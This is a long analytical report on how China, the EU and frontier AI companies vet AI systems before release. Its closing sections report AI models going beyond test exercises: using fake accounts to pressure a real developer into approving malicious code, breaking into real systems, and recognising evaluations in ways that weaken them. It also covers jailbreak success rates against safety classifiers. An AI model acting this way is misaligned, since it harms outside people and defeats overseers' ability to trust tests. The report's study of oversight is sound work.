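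Outsiders can check very little of this. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available at or before launch. The companies could have tested the rest privately, and any company that filed must have done some testing.

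### Filings, waiting times and enforcement

The register has grown quickly. The figures below come from Bit Wise, Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, Zhu and Lü, and the CAC.

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

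Officials accepted about 63 services a month between May and October 2026, compared with about 20 a month in 2024. In Beijing, the average wait had fallen to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), and the city was offering applicants one-on-one guidance. Approvals may be faster because companies arrive better prepared or because officials look less closely, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

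The government announces only the services that succeed, so there is no public record of refusals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again, though some may have to keep doing this for a long time. The news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45% of China's 305 models had filed successfully, but the total included 60 models from academic institutions that may never have applied, so this figure is not a pass rate.

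Enforcement against unlicensed services began before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked permits under earlier rules, according to the lawyers Xie and Zhao (2023). On 30 April 2026, the CAC opened a four-month campaign against "disorder" in AI applications, and failure to file was among its first targets, according to MLex (2026).

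Xinhua (2026) reported that by early July officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products. But the campaign also covered weak content filters, manipulated training data and missing labels on AI-generated content, so the total doesn't show how many products had skipped the filing. Zhu and Lü describe one unnamed company that assumed its supplier's filing also covered its own app. Local officials disagreed and required the company to fix the problem.

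The Interim Measures' own penalties are mild at first. Where no other law sets a punishment, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and they suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. App stores may be a stronger deterrent. During the campaign, Huawei began checking filing status when reviewing apps for its store, which could keep an unfiled app from reaching most of its potential users.

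### Licensing and censorship

Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about how strict the system is. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms merely had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan on the models themselves, since two levels of government test them and either can hold them back. Zhang's description fits the lighter procedure for apps built on a filed model.

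The argument that the system mainly serves censorship rests on what officials look for. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected officials to focus mainly on content, and Bit Wise points out that deciding which models go online would give the government a much stronger tool for social control. The national standard also protects privacy and prohibits discrimination, which is hard to dismiss as censorship, but its emphasis on "socialist core values" supports the censorship argument.

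Both views can be right. China has shown that a government can test hundreds of AI services a year before launch and make companies change them. Opponents of licensing in other countries often doubt that this is possible. But China has shown it only for a fairly simple kind of test, in which an official asks a question and reads the answer. Tests for dangerous capabilities take much longer and need specialists in fields such as biology and network security.

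To run such tests, the CAC could use its existing power to delay a launch and its existing access to the model without its filters. It would also need to change who has to file, because a company that builds a model capable of attacking computer networks but uses it only in-house does not have to file it.

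## High-risk AI in the European Union and conformity assessment

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, leaves most of the testing of high-risk systems to the companies that make them, whereas in China officials test a chatbot before the public can use it. A company checks its system against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and puts it on sale. The EU has long used this procedure, called conformity assessment, for products such as toys and lifts. For some systems, an outside organisation called a notified body has to do the checking. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows how well the procedure works for AI.

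### From classification to sale

For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is the provider under the Act, and an employer that uses the software is the deployer. Most of the duties before sale fall on the provider.

The provider must first determine whether its system is high-risk. A system counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. It can also count as high-risk if its use falls in one of eight areas listed in Annex III to the Act. These areas include biometrics, education, policing, the courts, and employment, which includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

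A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite being in one of these areas, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. The provider must then record its reasoning and register the system. Software that scores people on how well they are likely to do a job doesn't qualify for this exception, because the Act excludes systems that profile people. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice, whereas a New York employer can avoid the city's audit law by giving the tool's score no more weight than an interview (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

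Risk management comes next and continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider lists the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable. For software that ranks job applicants, the obvious risk is discrimination. A model trained on the records of a company that mostly hired men might give lower scores to applicants who have taken career breaks. The provider could retrain it without the information about career breaks and test it again.

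The Act requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The provider might decide that women must reach the shortlist at no less than 0.9 times the rate of equally qualified men. Because each provider chooses its own acceptance criterion, a competitor could settle on 0.7, and both could conclude that their software complies.

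The provider records the system's design, training data, test results and known limits in technical documentation. It also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for areas such as design, data, testing and incidents, with named people responsible for them.

Then the provider assesses itself. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks:

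1. The quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. The technical documentation shows that the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. The way the company developed the software, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation.

If the provider is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking familiar from other products, and registers the software in an EU database. No official has to read the documentation before the sale, but the database will let the public see which products exist and what they are for. New York has no equivalent. Employers will also have to tell applicants when they use such a system.

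### When an outside body must check

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the conformity assessment procedure for a high-risk AI system depends on the type of system and sometimes on whether technical standards exist.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants, or another system in the seven non-biometric areas | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
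| Biometric system where such standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in a product such as a medical device | Whoever that product's own law requires |

A notified body is usually a private company that a national authority has approved to assess conformity. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and afterwards monitors the quality system. It can ask for more evidence, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. This check is much more demanding than the one in Annex VI because someone who did not build the system can reject the provider's choice of tests.

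But the provider may choose any notified body, and pays for the work. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors, with poor results. If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, however, a public supervisor acts as the notified body.

A 2026 amendment created another arrangement for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. The provider still pays, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). But the notified body should have less incentive to please the provider, because it depends on the Commission for the assignment.

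### What the standards decide

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level. Engineers need more specific criteria, and the EU relies on technical standards to provide them. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may use other methods but must justify them.

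In May 2023, the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). The other standards were still in development.

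CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI. Like the US software form, the standard covers how a company runs its work. A seller of ranking software could follow it perfectly and still have no official guidance on how much bias is too much. While other standards are missing, providers of biometric systems have to go to a notified body. If the delays continue, face recognition will get more outside scrutiny than legislators probably intended, while hiring software will get less guidance and no additional scrutiny.

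Some gaps are hard to fill because they are not really technical. For example, someone has to decide how many qualified women a hiring tool may wrongly reject, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that the private standards bodies will have to make broad discretionary choices about protecting fundamental rights. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has since taken up the matter with the Commission.

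### Changes after the assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment if it makes a substantial modification. This means a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The ranking company would need a new assessment if it started selling its software to choose which employees to dismiss, but not if it only redesigned the menus.

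It is less clear when retraining requires a new assessment. Some systems keep learning after sale, and the Act lets a provider describe future changes in its documentation and cover them in the first assessment. The ranking company could state, for example, that it will retrain the model every month and release a version only if it passes the same tests. It would then not need a new assessment every month. But the provider decides how broadly to describe the planned changes and, for self-assessed software, whether a later change fits the description. Boeing had the same freedom when it judged that its redesign of MCAS did not require a new safety analysis.

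An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants also becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, because it has changed the system's purpose. Under the 2026 amendment, the chatbot's developer then has to supply documentation and technical access and disclose known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Many developers may add such a restriction to their terms. An employer that ignored it would have to assess a system whose workings it could hardly examine.

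### The new dates

The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay them and make other changes. Parliament and the Council adopted an amended version in July 2026, and blamed the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
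| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the Annex III areas, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If a provider lawfully sells even one copy of its ranking software before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling that type and model to private employers without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. This rewards companies for rushing products out just before that date. Hiring software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but it gives providers a reason to call each change insignificant.

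The product rules also have a staffing problem. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them under certain conditions. But they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the rules for those products take effect. The EU has moved machinery out of this system, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028.

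### PIP and the limits of a certificate

The case of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how little a notified body's certificate may cover. PIP's implants carried CE marking, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system and examined its design file. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010 and stopped the sales. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

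The certificate was evidence that PIP's design and procedures were suitable on paper. It did not mean that anyone had tested the gel in the implants PIP was shipping. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of finished implants. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland and argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

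In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. However, they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law to decide whether they owed patients compensation. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. PIP had set out to deceive the company, but a check that works only if the manufacturer is honest provides little more evidence than the manufacturer's own claims.

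The EU changed its medical device rules clearly with PIP in mind. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which took full effect in 2021, made them compulsory at least once every five years and required notified bodies to test samples during these visits. For the highest-risk devices, auditors also had to check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material a company had bought matched the number of devices it had made. Lead auditors had to rotate, and governments supervised the notified bodies more closely.

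The AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies is closer to the old medical rules, because it requires periodic audits, during which the notified body may run further tests, but not surprise visits. A company could commit the software equivalent of PIP's fraud by submitting one model for assessment and running a cheaper one for customers. The swap would be easier to hide than PIP's barrels of silicone, but a notified body could detect it by comparing digital fingerprints of the approved model and the one in use. AI inside a medical device will still undergo the stricter medical audits.

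### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, separately from high-risk systems. A provider can release one without approval or a conformity assessment, but must document the model and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

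A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises the procedure for models with systemic risk. At least two weeks before launch, the provider completes a framework with measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached. It tests the model, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and may go ahead with development or release only if it decides that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

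The code requires a safety margin in this decision. Suppose a provider sets a tier for models that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and its testers find that the current model comes close. The testers may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may gain new ones later, and users may get around its safeguards. A cautious provider would therefore treat the model as having already reached the tier. The code does not fix the size of the margin, so a less cautious provider could reach a different decision from the same tests.

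The provider has to send the AI Office a report on the model before release, with its risk analysis and any external evaluations, but does not have to wait for an answer. The Office therefore receives the information that an approval procedure would give it, and the provider loses no sales waiting for approval. After release, signatories are also supposed to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, and let them publish their findings.

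The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the code separates the people in a company who own a risk from those who oversee, monitor and provide assurance about it. This could help if the people providing assurance can overrule a product team, though both ultimately work for the same managers. Many frontier companies had already written similar release policies.

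Signing the code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Following the code does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament's researchers found that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models.

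Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has to build a case before using these powers, and it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

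### Is self-assessment too weak?

Critics of self-assessment can point out that it leaves many decisions to the party that profits from the sale. The seller of ranking software classifies it, picks the tests and thresholds, and judges the results. Even an honest seller can get these decisions wrong, because a team that has worked on a product for two years will tend to find its remaining risks acceptable, as Boeing's engineers did.

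The Act allows the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to hiring and the other non-biometric areas after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission will struggle to judge how well self-assessment prevents harm until well after December 2027, because there will be no record to examine before then.

Supporters of self-assessment answer that authorities can inspect the documentation later, order a product off the market and fine the provider. That argument depends on those authorities existing and having competent staff. The 2026 amendment cites delays in setting them up as a reason for postponing the rules, which weakens the case for relying on them to catch what providers miss.

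Sending every system to a notified body would not necessarily solve this. PIP had a notified body, and Gujarat's outside auditors were unreliable until new rules made them independent of the plants and subject to backchecks. The AI Act's ordinary procedure includes neither that independence nor backchecks.

### Is the procedure too costly?

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. If a company sells its ranking software to 1,000 employers, that is about €24 to €40 per customer. With only ten customers, it is €2,385 to €4,040 each, enough to put off some small employers. A per-system estimate also leaves out products that companies decide not to launch in Europe, which are much harder to count.

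In an amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union, EU legislators conceded part of the argument, stating that late standards and national arrangements made the burden "heavier than expected". The amendment lets smaller companies use a simplified technical documentation form, which notified bodies must accept. It also requires the Commission to identify, by August 2027, duties that it can limit where another product law already gives the same protection. Most of this concerns uncertainty and duplication, so it is weaker evidence that testing hiring software for bias, or recording the results, costs more than it is worth.

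Requiring outside assessment can cause delays, as it did for medical devices. Notified bodies could not handle all the applications under the stricter rules that followed the PIP breast implant scandal. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, partly to keep hospitals from losing products they needed. Requiring notified bodies to assess every hiring tool could create a similar backlog, and few people are qualified to do the work so far.

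Spot checks like Gujarat's would cost far less. An authority could pick registered hiring tools at random and repeat some of the tests on data the provider had never seen. The Act already lets authorities request documents and, where necessary, test a system, but it doesn't specify how many systems they must check.

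## Frontier AI companies and the conditions they set for release

The EU's code of practice leaves the developer of a frontier model to decide which risks are acceptable. Some developers had written rules for that decision long before the code existed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Laws in California and New York now require large developers to publish one. Each company still writes its own conditions, tests its own models and decides whether they pass. It can also change the conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its most important one, a promise to stop if it could not make its models safe enough.

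### How an if-then policy works

A company names a dangerous capability, such as guiding a science graduate through making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company promises not to continue training or release the model until it has added safeguards that it specified in advance.

Under this design, a company doesn't have to apply safeguards to models too weak to need them. It can also make commitments about risks that do not exist yet. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version. In that version, it grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, and left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more.

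A badly run test for a dangerous capability makes the model look safe. A low score can mean that the model can't help with a weapon, or that the testers didn't get the best out of it. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The admission appears in its log of policy changes, where the company judged the resulting risk to be low (Anthropic, 2026).

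Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late. Its revised policy extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, so that testers would not have to rush. These were small lapses, and the company disclosed them voluntarily. However, a utility that missed a test at Vogtle could not have resolved the problem by amending its own licence.

### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

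Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do so.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's replies and block dangerous material. Anthropic exempts some trusted users, monitors conversations for misuse, and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. ASL-3 also includes protections against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's 2024 plans included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

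The published evidence for the classifiers is unusually good because it includes a failure rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports a test of 10,000 synthetic attacks on a version of Claude, in which the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but required 23.7% more computation. In a public challenge in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on almost any question.

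A defence that lets 4.4% of attempts succeed would be poor protection against someone who could keep trying. If attempts were independent, sixteen would give better than even odds of at least one success. In practice they are not, monitoring may catch a persistent attacker, and building a weapon takes many answers rather than one. The figure is therefore useful for comparing defences, but it does not measure how much harder a defence makes it to build a weapon.

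Anthropic also narrowed its security standard eight days before the release of Opus 4, when it had to meet that standard. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders, or by any insider working for a state. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been realistic, since a determined employee is hard to stop. But a condition for release is worth much less if the company can change it about a week before having to meet it.

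In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page document, which a security blogger summarized in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). According to the summary, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Whatever caused the gap, the attacks that Sharma and colleagues simulated could not have revealed it, because they tested how well the classifiers worked, not whether the company would keep them fully in place.

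### Giving up the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised the public that the company would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained why in a post that Williams and Freund summarise.

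Karnofsky's main reason is competition. Catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Some of the later safeguards were also not achievable. The research institute RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

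Anthropic said its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

The worry about incentives arose in practice on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. This does not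 prove bad faith, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, but the company was making a close call in which one answer would have been burdensome for it.

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. They thought dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, but releasing a model after reporting that risk is high would not be. They argue that if the problem is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation.

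Other critics felt misled about how firm the promise had been. The first version, from 2023, already had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this when any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

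Karnofsky's strongest reason is the point about incentives, which counts against any release condition that a company enforces on itself. Removing the penalty for crossing a threshold should make a company more willing to admit that its model has crossed it, but the admission would no longer stop anything. An outside body could avoid this trade-off because it would not bear the penalty for deciding that a model had crossed the threshold.

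### The version now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. This version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
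| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against state hackers |
| Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' capabilities, behaviour and monitoring in risk reports | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
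| Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Research into better security, central logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review | A strong argument covering thieves, malicious employees and the models themselves |

The standard in the right-hand column is close to a safety case. Anthropic expects to meet the standard in the first row continuously but does not guarantee that it will. It commits to requiring a strong argument, and to delaying models until it has one, if it builds a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same.

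Risk reports, new in version 3.0, are the main source of evidence. Every three to six months the company publishes one describing what its models can do, how it limits the danger, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the justification depends heavily on rivals imposing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve it too.

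These reports are not strictly a gate, because Anthropic does not have to publish one before each release. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewer. To limit conflicts of interest, a reviewing organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on work from companies like it, a standard that Gujarat's auditors would not have met.

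In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the last threshold in the table, dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. The policy defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings what previously took two. For example, if models normally improved ninefold in a year, measured in effective computing power, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. Crossing a major threshold without the required safeguards would have meant a pause under the 2023 approach, whereas version 3.4 committed the company to more research, logging, testing and review.

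### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a scored comparison

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability in biology, hacking or AI research needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the final decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels and requires a safety case review before the company launches a model that has reached one. Google DeepMind's executives also make the final decision.

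*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate, set a capability threshold for pausing development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

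The ranking depends on the criteria chosen, and it measures documents, so a company could raise its score by writing a better document. The missing risk tolerances matter more than the exact percentages, because a company that concludes its risk is "low" without stating a tolerance has not said what level of risk would have been too high.

### The argument that the models are safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company can try to demonstrate that its models are not secretly dangerous. It divides the argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly. Another is that the misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm. Others concern harmful tendencies Anthropic might have missed, and whether its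 monitoring would stop them in time.

The claim that severe, unknown misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely" rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, how the company trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. Each line of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

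Combining weaker pieces of evidence in this way is legitimate only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and a test flags a misaligned model 80% of the time and never flags a sound one. A pass reduces the probability of misalignment to about 2.2%. A pass on a second test of the same quality reduces it to about 0.4% if the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, but adds nothing if the model fools both tests in the same way. A model that hides its aims from testers could do this, and the report lists undetected awareness of testing among its limitations.

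METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's models as of July was probably low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

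The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited can be sound, and version 3.4 allows for it while risk is merely plausible. But the argument stops holding as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the company needs better evidence about whether they are aligned before those limits disappear.

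### Models that suspect a test

Most evidence about a model's intentions comes from behavioural tests, in which researchers observe what a model does in a given situation. A failure is very informative because it shows, without further testing, that the model is capable of the behaviour and will sometimes engage in it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

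A clean result is much weaker evidence. If a newer model behaved well in all 43 runs, its true failure rate in that test could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. More clean runs would lower that figure, but they would not show how the model behaves in situations nobody thought to test, or when its input suggests that nobody is watching.

Newer models have behaved better, but the two organisations that examined them disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations: improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Either would produce the same good test results, but models that behave well because they recognise a test may behave worse in real use.

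The problem has grown since. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If 1,000 such tests showed no misbehaviour, the failure rate would appear to be below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and those 40 alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

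This calculation assumes the worst case, in which suspicion makes the other 960 runs worthless. A model can suspect that it is in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and discounted the evidence that they were not. A model that suspects a test just as often in ordinary work is easier to assess, because the tests then resemble that work. The 96% figure makes Mythos 5.2's good behaviour in those tests poor evidence that it wasn't pretending, though it does not show that it was.

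Researchers can get better evidence by training a model to have a hidden harmful aim, then testing whether colleagues who don't know about it can detect it. This measures the catch rate directly, as Tuan and Sanyal did by planting faults in their agents, although a deliberately planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings for signs that its behaviour depends on being observed, or build tests from real tasks. Monitoring actual use helps too, but it finds some problems only after release.

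### How much outsiders get to see

An outside reviewer who sees only the finished report can't supply much assurance. For the October review, METR had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and it called its own work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. After receiving comments, METR made only clarifications and changes to wording and some points of method. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish may hold back criticism without being asked to.

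The arrangement changed on 15 October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people at outside evaluator METR employee-like access").

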